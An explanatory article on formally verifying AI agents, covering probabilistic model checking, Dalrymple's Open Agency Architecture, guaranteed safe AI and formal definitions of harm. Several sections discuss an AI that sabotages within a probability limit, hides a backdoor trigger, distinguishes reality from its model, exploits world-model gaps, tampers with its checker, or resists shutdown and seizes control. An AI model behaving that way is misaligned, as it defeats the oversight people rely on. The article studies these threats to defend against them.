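# Formally verifying that an AI system respects coarse human preferences and avoids catastrophe

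## What it means to prove something about a learned agent

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as its designers require. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips, communication protocols and aircraft controllers. In 2022 the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed extending it to advanced AI. His plan was to build a mathematical model of the world, train an AI agent inside it, and look for a proof that the agent respects a rough statement of what people want and does not cause a catastrophe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) later described a family of such approaches. Each combines a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a specification of the effects people will accept and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification in that model.

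A proof is about mathematical objects, so to prove something about a controller running in a factory, someone must first describe mathematically the controller, its surroundings and the requirement it has to meet. Most errors arise in this step.

### Policies and models

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action based on what it has observed. An engineer can write a simple policy by hand, such as a thermostat's. Reinforcement learning instead produces a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total reward tends to rise. The resulting policy is often a neural network, a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. The training algorithm sets these numbers, and reading them gives little idea of what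 the agent will do in a new situation.

The usual mathematical setting for both the training and the proof is the Markov decision process, which is about the simplest world model there is. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states with a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and each action available there. These probabilities don't depend on how the system reached its present state. Labels on the states mark the facts of interest, such as "catastrophe".

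A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy makes that choice, only chance remains, and the result is a Markov chain, in which each state has a single distribution over successors. In a proof about a learned agent, the policy can be a neural network. If the model has three states, the verifier can run the network once in each, record the actions it picks, and complete the proof without using the network again. A network that reads temperatures and pressures as real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, so the verifier must bound its output over whole ranges of them at once, which is much harder.

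High reward does not make this exercise unnecessary. Volk and colleagues analyze a children's board game, First Orchard, in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the trees. The model has about 22,500 states. Their program, Storm, found the policy that wins most often, with probability 0.6314. That policy picks all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.7726, while a policy chosen for that goal does so with probability 0.9120. Winning requires picking all the fruit, including the cherries, but the first policy gets no credit for cherries picked in a lost game, so the probability of picking all the cherries has to be checked separately.

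### Specifications

A specification is a formal statement of which courses of events are acceptable. Computer scientists usually write it in a temporal logic, which adds words for time ("always", "eventually", "until") to ordinary logic. For example, "a catastrophe never happens" becomes "always, not catastrophe".

In a world with any randomness "never" is often too much to ask, so some temporal logics include probabilities. In probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, the basic building block is a bounded "until". As *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012) explains it, the formula compares a limit with the probability that one condition comes true within the next *n* steps while another holds up to that point. Leave the second condition empty, and the formula covers demands of the form "within *n* steps, catastrophe has probability at most *p*":

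P≤p [ F≤n catastrophe ]

Here F stands for "at some point in the future". The fuller version is useful when people want something good to last, as in "the power stays on until an engineer shuts the plant down".

### A plant with three states

Take a controller that runs an industrial plant. The plant is Normal, Strained or in Catastrophe, and with the controller's policy filled in, each step has these probabilities:

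| From | To Normal | To Strained | To Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Strained | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The specification is that, starting from Normal, the probability of catastrophe within three steps is at most 0.005.

After one step the plant is Normal with probability 0.9 and Strained with probability 0.1. It cannot have failed yet, because it cannot go directly from Normal to Catastrophe. It fails in the second step with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The probability that it is Strained after two steps is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.094, so it fails in the third step with probability 0.094 × 0.01 = 0.00094. The total probability of failure over the three steps is 0.00194, which is below 0.005, so the policy meets the specification.

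One can check the sum by listing every course of events. Eleven different three-step histories start from Normal, and three of them end in Catastrophe:

- Normal, Strained, Catastrophe, and still there a step later: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Normal, Normal, Strained, Catastrophe: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0009
- Normal, Strained, Strained, Catastrophe: 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.00004

They add up to 0.00194 again. There is nothing more to the proof than this.

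Suppose instead that training had rewarded only output and produced a policy that keeps a Strained plant at full load, where it fails with probability 0.05 per step. The first history on the list would then have probability 0.005 and the second 0.0045. The sum of these two alone exceeds the limit, so we can reject the policy by the same arithmetic before anyone switches the plant on.

The number of steps matters as much as the probability. Under the original policy, the chance of catastrophe is 0.0048 within six steps and 0.0057 within seven, so the policy meets the limit of 0.005 for six steps but not seven. Given unlimited time, the plant fails with probability 1, after 1,060 steps on average.

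### Verifiers and certificates

A verifier does the same job for models that are too large to work through by hand. Computing the answer automatically from a model of the system is called model checking. Storm, for instance, builds the full set of states and solves equations that relate each state's probability to those of its successors. It can do this for one fixed policy or for all policies at once. If even the worst possible policy stays below the limit, there is no need to examine the network.

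Above all, a verifier should be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when the property is false in the model. A sound verifier may still fail to prove things that are true. For the plant, a crude verifier could use only the facts that the first step cannot fail and that each later step fails with probability at most 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.02 on the probability of failure. That bound is correct but above 0.005, so the verifier would have to return "not proved" for a policy that meets the requirement.

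Verifiers are programs, and programs have bugs. Verifiers can also give wrong answers because of unsound algorithms, rounding errors, or faults in the external software they call. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the verifier produce, along with its answer, a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

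For the plant, a certificate could be a short list of upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe, one for each state and number of steps left. (From Catastrophe itself the bound is always 1.)

| Steps left | From Normal | From Strained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.002 | not needed |

The checker confirms that each bound is at least the average of the bounds one step later, weighted by the transition probabilities. The last check, 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.011 = 0.002, passes, and 0.002 is below the limit. Any list that passes is a valid set of upper bounds, even if some entries are inexact (the true value for the entry 0.011 is 0.0104) or an untrusted program guessed them.

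Chatterjee and colleagues apply the same idea to catastrophes, or any other target states, with no limit on the number of steps. They proved their rules correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, and generated their checker from that proof. The split between finding a proof and checking it is a large part of why AI-written proofs are attractive. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one takes a few hundred lines of code that people can read.

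### Why not just test it?

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails on average once in a million trials has a 37% chance of completing a million trials without a failure, so a million failure-free trials are weak evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. The chance falls to 5% at about three million trials, which is how many failure-free trials a tester needs to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million.

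*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no worse than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death, and more if any occurred. A hundred cars driving day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. By June 2026, its successor Waymo had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver, but largely in cars that were already carrying passengers rather than in tests before release.

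Stricter targets would take impractically long to test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with probability one in a billion per ten-hour flight. Running one copy until its first expected failure would take over a million years, and running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114. By a rule of thumb in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), an observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure.

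Software trials often take little time or computation. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet their target after 16 days of testing. For the three-state plant, three million simulated runs would produce about 5,800 catastrophes and give a probability of 0.00194, plus or minus 0.00005, without the need for a proof. But a simulator is also a world model, so simulated trials depend on the same assumption as a proof. A proof covers the whole model rather than a sample of it, which starts to matter when the limit is one in a billion or when someone is searching for the one input that makes the agent fail.

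Tests in the real world do not need a model, but they assume that future conditions will resemble the tested ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases have to be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody at the time knew how to carry an estimate from one environment to another. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles safely, after which people get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. (They also say that a million safe miles means a failure rate "probably" below one in a million, which is 63% confidence by the formula above.) An agent with a hidden backdoor, which misbehaves only on a secret trigger, could pass any number of ordinary tests.

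### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers every case in the model. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the guarantee as one "for all possible events in the system", which for the plant are the eleven histories. They don't include a fire in the control room or an operator overriding the controller, and the proof gives no probability for either. Littlewood and Strigini considered such omissions from the model a more fundamental problem than mistakes in the proofs themselves. Bridge builders can allow for a flawed model by adding extra strength, but software often has no clear equivalent.

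The numbers in the model can also be wrong. If a Strained plant really fails with probability 0.03 per step rather than the modeled 0.01, the limit is broken even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to discount for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a specification proved over *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, that bound is 0.997 for three steps but only 0.37 for a thousand, so guarantees over many steps need very accurate models.

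No theorem shows that 0.005 is the right limit, or that three steps is the right period. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society settle such figures by collective deliberation. The choice matters because the same proof holds for the plant whether a step lasts a year or a minute, even though the average wait for a catastrophe is 1,060 years in the first case and less than eighteen hours in the second.

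## The proposal to train and verify an agent inside a model of the world

A verifier needs a table of probabilities, a limit on catastrophe and a policy to check, and the three-state plant came with all three. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), Dalrymple described how people might obtain them if the plant were replaced by the whole world and the policy were a very capable AI system. Kolly and Segerie explained the plan at greater length in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread. In their one-sentence summary, AI systems that come close to human generality build the model, and the proof has to show that the trained agent "adheres to coarse preferences and avoids catastrophic outcomes".

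Coarse preferences are a short list of bad outcomes to avoid and basic goods to keep. Dalrymple leaves everything else that people value for later. He wants an AI system that could end the "acute risk period", when a careless or hostile developer could cause an existential catastrophe, without creating risks worse than the ones people already face. He concedes that this does not solve the problem of building an AI to which humanity could happily defer forever, and the system would be a stopgap while people work on that problem.

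Part of Dalrymple's reasoning is that a useful neural network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it. He therefore asks people to understand the world model and leaves checking the policy to the verifier. His example is Go, which has simple rules, but whose best policies are much better than anything people understand.

### From scientific papers to a deployed policy

The name comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which describes an AI system as an organization with separate roles, such as planning, carrying out tasks and auditing, instead of one opaque agent. Drexler specifies the roles and how they relate but not which systems fill them, so a very large model could fill any role.

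Dalrymple's proposal starts with the world model. AI systems that he calls modellers translate scientific knowledge into a formal language, and people review the result line by line, as programmers review code. Kolly and Segerie expect this to require going through about two million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information. The model would cover several scales at once. For a robot in a laboratory, it has to include enough chemistry to show whether an experiment could explode, but in a room with no experiment it can usually ignore molecules. To catch mistakes, some modellers generate courses of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. Where theories compete, or nobody can put a number on a risk, the model keeps a set of probability distributions (a credal set), and every later guarantee has to hold for the worst of them.

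Other AI systems, the elicitors, help people write down what they want in the same formal language. One requirement might be that the AI does not raise anyone's probability of dying. Here too, some of the systems search for counterexamples, which are histories that meet every listed requirement but that people would still hate. Each one shows that a requirement is missing.

Language models then suggest initial strategies, and reinforcement learning refines them inside the world model. This is model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent plans and practises against a model of its surroundings. The game-playing program MuZero works this way, although its model was not trained to be readable. A verified simulator searches for ways the current policy could go wrong and feeds them back into training. Because stakeholders will weigh the requirements differently, training produces several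 policies, and a bargaining procedure picks one that can't be improved for any stakeholder without making another worse off.

In Kolly and Segerie's account, the verifier must produce a certificate consisting of proofs that the policy meets each requirement with a probability inside a stated interval. People then examine the policy with more ordinary methods, such as red teaming (deliberately trying to make it misbehave), and compare its likely effects with what would happen without it. Some form of collective decision then determines whether to deploy it.

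Once deployed, the top-level policy works at a high level of abstraction. It trains narrower agents and assigns them tasks such as writing a program or moving a robot arm. Kolly and Segerie give a week as a possible time limit for the top-level policy and a minute for a narrow agent. When the time is up, Dalrymple would have people decide whether to redeploy the top-level policy, and the top-level policy decide whether to redeploy the narrow agents. Delegation makes the proof harder because the narrow agents don't exist yet when the verifier examines the top-level policy. Either the proof rests on assumptions about them or each one needs its own proof.

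### Four hypotheses

Dalrymple names four hypotheses and thinks the plan would work if all of them are true.

The *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that people can feasibly use credal sets to train a purely descriptive world model that covers "enough critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period", and that a group of humans can fully understand, in the sense in which people understand existing science. The hypothesis is false if every model that is complete and accurate enough is too large for people to understand. Kolly and Segerie add that the model must run efficiently enough to train an agent on. They knew of no earlier simulation that used infra-Bayesianism, the theory of credal sets that Dalrymple relies on, and they quote one of its inventors, Vanessa Kosoy, as saying that only three people fully understand it.

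Kolly and Segerie argue that the world model needs no physics more fundamental than quantum chemistry. They reason that an AI that passes verification would be too cautious to interfere with the particle physics experiments at CERN, so nobody has to model what would happen if it did. This works only if the model treats interference at CERN as having unknown and possibly terrible results. If the model left CERN out, verification would not rule out an AI that interfered there. Dalrymple expects the whole modelling effort to cost less than CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found that very implausible, and also doubted that anyone could use this method to build and run even a provably safe robot factory, which the reviewer regarded as about the least a useful AI should manage.

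The *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* concerns the specification. It is the hypothesis that there is a set of human-understandable numerical features of finite histories such that, if all of them are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable. It also includes the claim that some policy can, with high probability, keep the features near zero using technology within the reach of known science. Dalrymple compares this to protecting hearing, since someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. He hopes to build many of the features from a formal notion of the boundaries around people and other living things.

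A single case in which every feature stays near zero and the outcome is still a disaster refutes a particular list of features. The hypothesis itself fails if every list strict enough to exclude such cases is also too strict for any useful policy. One reader of Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) proposed a hard case in which AI-generated persuasion drives all of humanity effectively insane. Recognizing that catastrophe formally might require a theory of what counts as a good argument. Dalrymple replied that he would build few assumptions about human behavior into the model and penalize policies that pull the world away from its ordinary course, which should steer the search away from propaganda. He did not formally define the catastrophe.

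Under the *Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis*, it could become feasible to train policies whose performance a formally verified model checker can bound with high confidence, relative to the world model and the requirements. Capable AI systems would guide the checker in ways that can "only affect the checker's computational cost and not its correctness". The hypothesis also requires this to happen soon enough that a coalition able to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it. It fails if the bounds stay too loose to be useful at any affordable cost, or if they come too late. Another reader of the 2023 list objected that the world has far too many states for existing methods, which build a table of states by querying the network. Dalrymple agreed that those methods would not scale well, and proposed grouping infinitely many states into finitely many cells and carrying a range of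 probabilities for each cell, which gives bounds that hold for the full model even when they are loose.

The last, the *Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis*, is that people can put time limits on reinforcement learning so that high-performing agents avoid lock-in, meaning changes that nobody can later undo. It would count against this if agents trained under a deadline still found it worthwhile to lock in the future beyond it. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of the thesis. He first suggested a limit of some decades for the top-level policy, but by 2023 he was writing of days. The difference matters because a rough specification that is good enough for a week may fail over a generation.

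In 2023 Dalrymple gave the plan about a 30% chance of working in time. But he argues that if any of the hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, so the attempt will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". For model checking this is true almost by definition, because nobody deploys the policy without a proof. The argument is weaker for the world model and the specification, because a proof can be valid even if one of them omits a danger. People have to notice the omission themselves, and the AI systems that search for surprising or hateful histories can find only those that the world model can express.

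### Why an untrusted AI may look for the proof

The plan needs powerful AI before anyone has shown that it is safe, which looks circular. To avoid this, Dalrymple proposes using the AI inside algorithms, such as branch and bound, whose speed depends on clever guesses but whose correctness doesn't.

Suppose a policy reads one sensor value *x* between 0 and 1 and puts a stress of *x* − *x*² on a machine. The specification is that the stress stays below 0.8, which is true because the stress never exceeds 0.25. A simple verifier computes a crude upper bound on the stress over any range of *x* by subtracting the smallest *x*² from the largest *x*. For the full range, this gives 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high to prove the specification. If the verifier splits the range at 0.5, the bound is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the lower half and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the upper half. Both are below 0.8, which completes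 the proof.

An untrusted AI could choose where to split. If it chooses 0.1, the upper piece gets a bound of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and the verifier has to split again. A hostile AI could waste the verifier's time indefinitely with such choices. But it could never get the verifier to accept a limit of 0.2, because some piece always contains the point where the stress is 0.25, and the bound for that piece is at least 0.25.

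Kolly and Segerie proposed a first experiment along these lines with the model checker Storm. Researchers would record the choices that Storm's hand-written rules of thumb produce on many problems and train a language model to imitate them. They would then replace the rules with the language model and improve it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each problem solved.

The AI can usefully submit only a proof that a particular policy, combined with the world model, satisfies the specification. A small program then checks the proof. If people instead asked the AI whether a plan was safe, a persuasive wrong answer could do great harm. The checker and the computer system around it must also be correct, since an AI that could tamper with the checker would not need a valid proof. Dalrymple would have people formally verify both before they train any model large enough to cause a serious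 accident.

The search can be harmful even if the verification is sound. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 post restated the plan as a theorem about an AI that puts two strawberries on a plate and has no other large effect. The commenter pointed out that anything capable of finding such a policy also puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. Many policies may satisfy the same specification, and the searching AI has some influence over which ones people see. If the world model has a gap, a hostile AI can submit a policy that exploits it, along with a correct proof. Dalrymple's list includes a partial remedy: limit and penalize the complexity of the plans that people take out of the system, so that the plans are too simple to hide another powerful AI.

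### Does a proof rule out hidden aims?

Many AI safety researchers worry about inner misalignment, in which a network learns an aim other than the one its trainers rewarded. Such a network may behave well until it meets a situation that the training did not cover. Dalrymple holds that model checking could rule out the resulting bad behavior entirely, "relative to the formal specification", whether the cause is deception, a goal that generalized badly or something nobody has thought of.

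The reasoning is sound within the model, because a proof covers what the network does in every situation there, whether or not the verifier knows why the network does it. Suppose a plant controller behaves well until its clock reads midnight on New Year's Eve, then runs the plant at full load. If the model includes the clock, the verifier must cover midnight too, and the proof fails. If the model has no clock but the real controller can read one, the proof applies only to a simpler controller without that input. Cameras raise the same problem, because real pictures contain details that no simulator reproduces, and a network could use them to tell the real world from the model. The proof therefore has to cover every input the network could receive, including those the model would never generate.

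Even with a perfect model, a limit on probability leaves some room for sabotage. The original policy for the three-state plant has a 0.00194 probability of catastrophe within three steps, and the limit is 0.005. Consider a policy that acts in the same way except when the plant has been Strained for two steps in a row, when it wrecks the plant three times out of four. That situation arises after two steps with probability 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. The total probability of catastrophe is then

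0.001 + 0.0009 + 0.004 × 0.75 = 0.0049,

which is within the limit. A sound verifier would have to pass this policy.

Credal sets can help here. Suppose the engineers know only that a Strained plant stays Strained with a probability between 0.04 and 0.10, and that it becomes Normal less often as that probability rises. In the worst case, the saboteur's total rises to 0.0094, which exceeds the limit, while the original policy's total reaches only 0.0020. The commenter who discussed strawberries describes the plan's key hope as using enough worst-case reasoning to expose bad policies while keeping enough ordinary probability for good ones to pass. The approach works in this example because the saboteur relies on a rare event whose probability is uncertain. If the engineers had known that the probability was exactly 0.04, the sabotage would have passed.

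The claim about hidden aims depends on the specification and its limit, on the model covering the network's real inputs, and on the deployed program being identical to the one the verifier examined. These are substantial assumptions, but none requires anyone to understand what happens inside the network. Kolly and Segerie's version keeps interpretability research, which seeks that understanding, as an additional check. They say it may not be essential if model checking works, although Dalrymple expects at least one stakeholder to insist on some.

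### A deadline instead of an off switch

An agent that earns reward for finishing a task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Researchers have found it hard to design an off switch that the agent neither tries to press nor tries to keep people from pressing. Dalrymple proposes a timer instead. The agent's reward depends only on what happens up to a fixed time, except for a large penalty if the agent has not shut down by then.

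Suppose a task lasts *T* steps, each with a reward between *a* and *b*, and the penalty for still running at the deadline is *C* × *T* × (*b* − *a*). An agent that fails to stop with probability *q* can expect to earn at most *Tb* − *q* × *C* × *T* × (*b* − *a*). An agent that always stops on time earns at least *Ta*. If *q* is greater than 1/*C*, the first amount is smaller, so the best possible agent must stop on time with probability at least 1 − 1/*C*. With ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and *C* = 1,000, the penalty is 10,000. An agent with a 0.2% chance of running on would lose 20 on average, more than the 10 it could earn from the entire task.

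This theorem applies only to optimal agents, and it requires that there be a policy that shuts down with certainty. Training produces agents that are only approximately optimal, and they may have learned aims that extend past the deadline. For those agents, Dalrymple again relies on the verifier.

The timer also does not make an agent obedient before the deadline. Dalrymple gives the example of a laundry-folding robot with a ten-minute limit, which has no time to take over the world. But if it could make itself safe from interruption in two minutes, and thought the chance of an early shutdown was above 20%, doing so would be worth the time. The researcher John Wentworth pointed out that others with longer-term plans could offer the robot help with the laundry now in return for something that serves them later. And the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period would also be enough to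 seize control, so a deadline alone cannot make such a job safe.

The 2023 list therefore adds rules for scoring a policy. The score should depend on the whole history, including what the agent did along the way, because otherwise the ends could justify any means. It should also stop rising once success is likely enough, say at 98%, since an agent can nearly always gain a little more certainty by acquiring more power. The list also penalizes any departure from the course the world would have taken without powerful AI. On its own, this penalty would reward the agent for controlling people so that they behave as forecast. Dalrymple proposes leaving human decisions highly uncertain in the model, which should make not interfering with people the best way to keep the penalty low. Whether this works in practice depends on how one measures the departure, which he left open.

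Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, take another route to agents that don't resist shutdown. They train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent can prefer one ten-minute history to another, but it has no preference between a ten-minute history and a twenty-minute one, so it should have no reason to give anything up for extra time. These agents are meant to be indifferent to when the end comes, which would suit an operator who can't fix the time of a shutdown in advance, as a timer requires.

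### Guaranteed safe AI

By 2024 the plan had become part of a larger family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. Their definition requires the world model, specification and verifier to produce, together, a high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantee. It does not require the model to cover the whole world or the policy to come from reinforcement learning, so the plant controller would qualify.

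"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also ranks the ways of supplying each component by how much safety they would bring if they worked. For world models, the scale runs from level 0, which has no explicit model, to level 5, which requires a guarantee that holds in all possible worlds. Level 1 is a learned simulator that people can't interpret. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the models are sound abstractions of physical law. The Open Agency Architecture belongs at level 3 because people have to understand the entire model. Dalrymple also wants to ground high-level concepts in low-level physics, which points toward level 4.

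Specifications are rated from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a specification that covers everything people might want in every context. The original proposal belongs in the upper part of this scale because it calls for formal requirements that people have read and approved. It deliberately stays below level 7, on the bet that specifying coarse preferences is enough for now.

The verifier scale runs from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, through several kinds of testing to formal proof at level 10. Dalrymple's plan is near the top, with sound bounds on probabilities rather than a proof that nothing can ever go wrong. An approach at level 0 on any of the three scales lacks a component and so falls outside the definition.

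A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another. People learn little about the world from a flawless proof about a simulator they can't read, and a carefully audited model is of limited use if the only check is a few test runs.

### Proofs about an AI and proofs about its products

The phrase "provably safe AI" can refer to a proof about the AI system itself, for example that a network never gives a certain output. It can also refer to a proof about something the AI produces, such as a program, a controller design or a plan. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* describes one aim of the field in this second sense, as getting "not-fully-trusted AIs to produce highly trusted outputs". It also describes a gatekeeper, which stands between people and a potentially dangerous system and lets through only provably safe actions.

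The Open Agency Architecture combines the two, because the policy it verifies is an AI agent that was itself found by a more powerful AI. According to ARIA, the British research agency that went on to fund Dalrymple's work, the certificates have to show that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. They don't cover the system that found the controller. Dalrymple would keep that system in a sealed computing environment and take out only much smaller policies that come with proofs. Keeping the system sealed depends on computer security and on the people who run it.

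The second version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* puts more emphasis on products, with tools that let large groups of AI agents write formally verified software and other artifacts. Some products are much harder to verify than others. For a program that sorts a list, the specification fits on one line (the output has the same entries, in order), and the world model only has to describe how the programming language works. A policy that acts in the world for a week needs a model of everything it could affect in that week, including people.

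## Formal definitions of harm and catastrophe

A complete specification for an AI system that acts among people for a week would have to cover everything they value. Dalrymple's plan works only if a much shorter specification is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

His 2022 proposal rests the argument on two implications involving Q, some formal property of the course of events. If everything goes as people would want on reflection, then Q holds, and if Q holds, then the AI has not killed everyone. The first condition is so much stronger than the last that many different properties could serve as Q, and the plan needs only one. His 80-decibel limit for protecting people's hearing shows how little Q might contain.

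Safety depends only on the second implication. The 80-decibel limit fails the first, because it would rule out rock concerts, which people value. A specification like this deprives people of things they value for as long as it applies, so it is easier to accept as a stopgap than as a permanent rule.

### Boundaries

Dalrymple was optimistic about finding Q largely because of work on boundaries by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. A boundary, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border, separates the inside of a living system from the outside. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch describes boundaries as a concept missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory. His formal definition, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, builds on the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest, so that anyone who knows the blanket's state learns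 nothing more about the inside by looking outside.

Critch divides the world into the organism's interior (V, for viscera), the active boundary through which it acts (A), the passive boundary through which it perceives (P) and the environment (E). He then defines infiltration as

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where the prime marks the next time step and I is conditional mutual information, measured in bits. The formula measures how much the environment helps to predict the organism's next interior state and actions, for someone who already knows its present interior and boundary. Critch combines the steps by, for example, averaging them or taking the largest. A specification could require the agent to keep this number small for every person.

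Dalrymple expects such a rule to cover violence and pandemics, in which something forces its way across a boundary from outside. It does not cover cancer, which grows inside the boundary, and an AI that removed a tumor without permission would break the rule. He accepts this because humanity can survive without a cure for cancer. The rule also does not cover cutting off a town's water, since that does not cross anyone's skin. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he agrees that clean water and clean air would probably need separate clauses.

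The formula measures information rather than damage. Suppose a robot with a knife stands beside a sleeping person and tosses a coin to decide whether to stab. Looking at the robot reveals whether there will be a wound, so infiltration in that step is 1 bit. If the robot stabs with probability 0.001, infiltration falls to about 0.011 bits. If it always stabs, infiltration is zero, because anyone who knows the model can predict the wound without looking. The stabbing would still violate Critch's full definition, which also requires that the organism go on following its own decision rule. A causal version of the formula, which measures what would change if someone intervened on the robot, would avoid the problem.

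Under this definition, information that arrives through the senses doesn't count as infiltration. Propaganda that destroys a person's judgment arrives through the eyes and ears, so the definition is little help with the mass persuasion that Dalrymple's critics worry about.

Dalrymple himself raises the case of surgery. A patient may want a surgeon to cut out a tumor, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation. Critch answers that a crossing is not a violation if it follows the organism's own decision rule, as when two single-celled paramecia open up to exchange DNA. Dalrymple would prefer a theory of such "boundary protocols", but in 2024 he did not see how to work out the mathematics. Readers have also raised euthanasia, small doses of alcohol, broken promises and, in a comment on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, the killing of Hitler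 in 1940.

Finding the boundaries is also difficult in practice. People move, so no fixed set of physical variables can form a person's blanket, and *unsupervised agent discovery* (2025) notes that all real boundaries leak. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) treats separation as a matter of degree, with a value between 0 and 1 at each point in space. A specification based on this measure would need a threshold, which the mathematics doesn't supply. Critch's formula also assumes a single clock for the whole world. In the dialogue, Dalrymple calls this "clearly inadequate" and favors ordering events by which ones can influence others. Garrabrant wants to remove time from the definition altogether.

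### Counterfactual harm

A boundary rule is about how an effect reaches a person. The most widely accepted philosophical account of harm is about whether the person ends up worse off: an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. An agent in situation *x* takes action *a*, and outcome *y* follows. Compared with a default action *ā*, the harm is

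h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome *y\** that the default action might have produced. P is the probability that the default action would have produced *y\**, given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Taking the maximum with zero prevents gains in some cases from canceling losses in others.

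Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients survive under either treatment. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived untreated.

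A limit on the death rate can't separate the two treatments. Richens and colleagues also prove more generally that, under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on situations, actions and outcomes, some change in the environment makes the objective favor a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if a less harmful alternative would serve the person at least as well. Retraining in the changed environment does not help.

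Counting harm this way requires a world model with causal equations that show what would have happened to the same patient under a different action. A Markov decision process contains only the probabilities of outcomes, which are the same for both treatments. The survival rates alone imply only that each treatment harms between 0 and 20% of patients, so a sound verifier would have to assume 20% for both.

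The simple formula fails when one cause preempts another. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues fix this by comparing the theft with a world in which neither Alice nor Eve robs him. But they don't always use that comparison. If Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice can spare him only by shooting him, they let Eve's torture go ahead in the comparison and find that Alice did no overall harm. They give this case the same causal diagram as one in which Alice steals one dollar from Bob to prevent Eve from stealing two, yet they count Alice's theft as harm. Someone writing a specification can't wait to choose the right comparison after the event, as a person judging a case can, and has to choose in advance for everything the agent might do.

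### Harm as actual causation

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a more elaborate notion of cause that handles these cases without a separate choice. In their definition, an event harms a person if

- u(o) < d, meaning that the outcome *o* is worse for the person than a default level of well-being *d*, and
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused *o* rather than a better outcome *o′*.

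An event causes the worse outcome if replacing it with the alternative, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, would lead to the better outcome. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the heart attack shows no harm. But the cannonball did not actually kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

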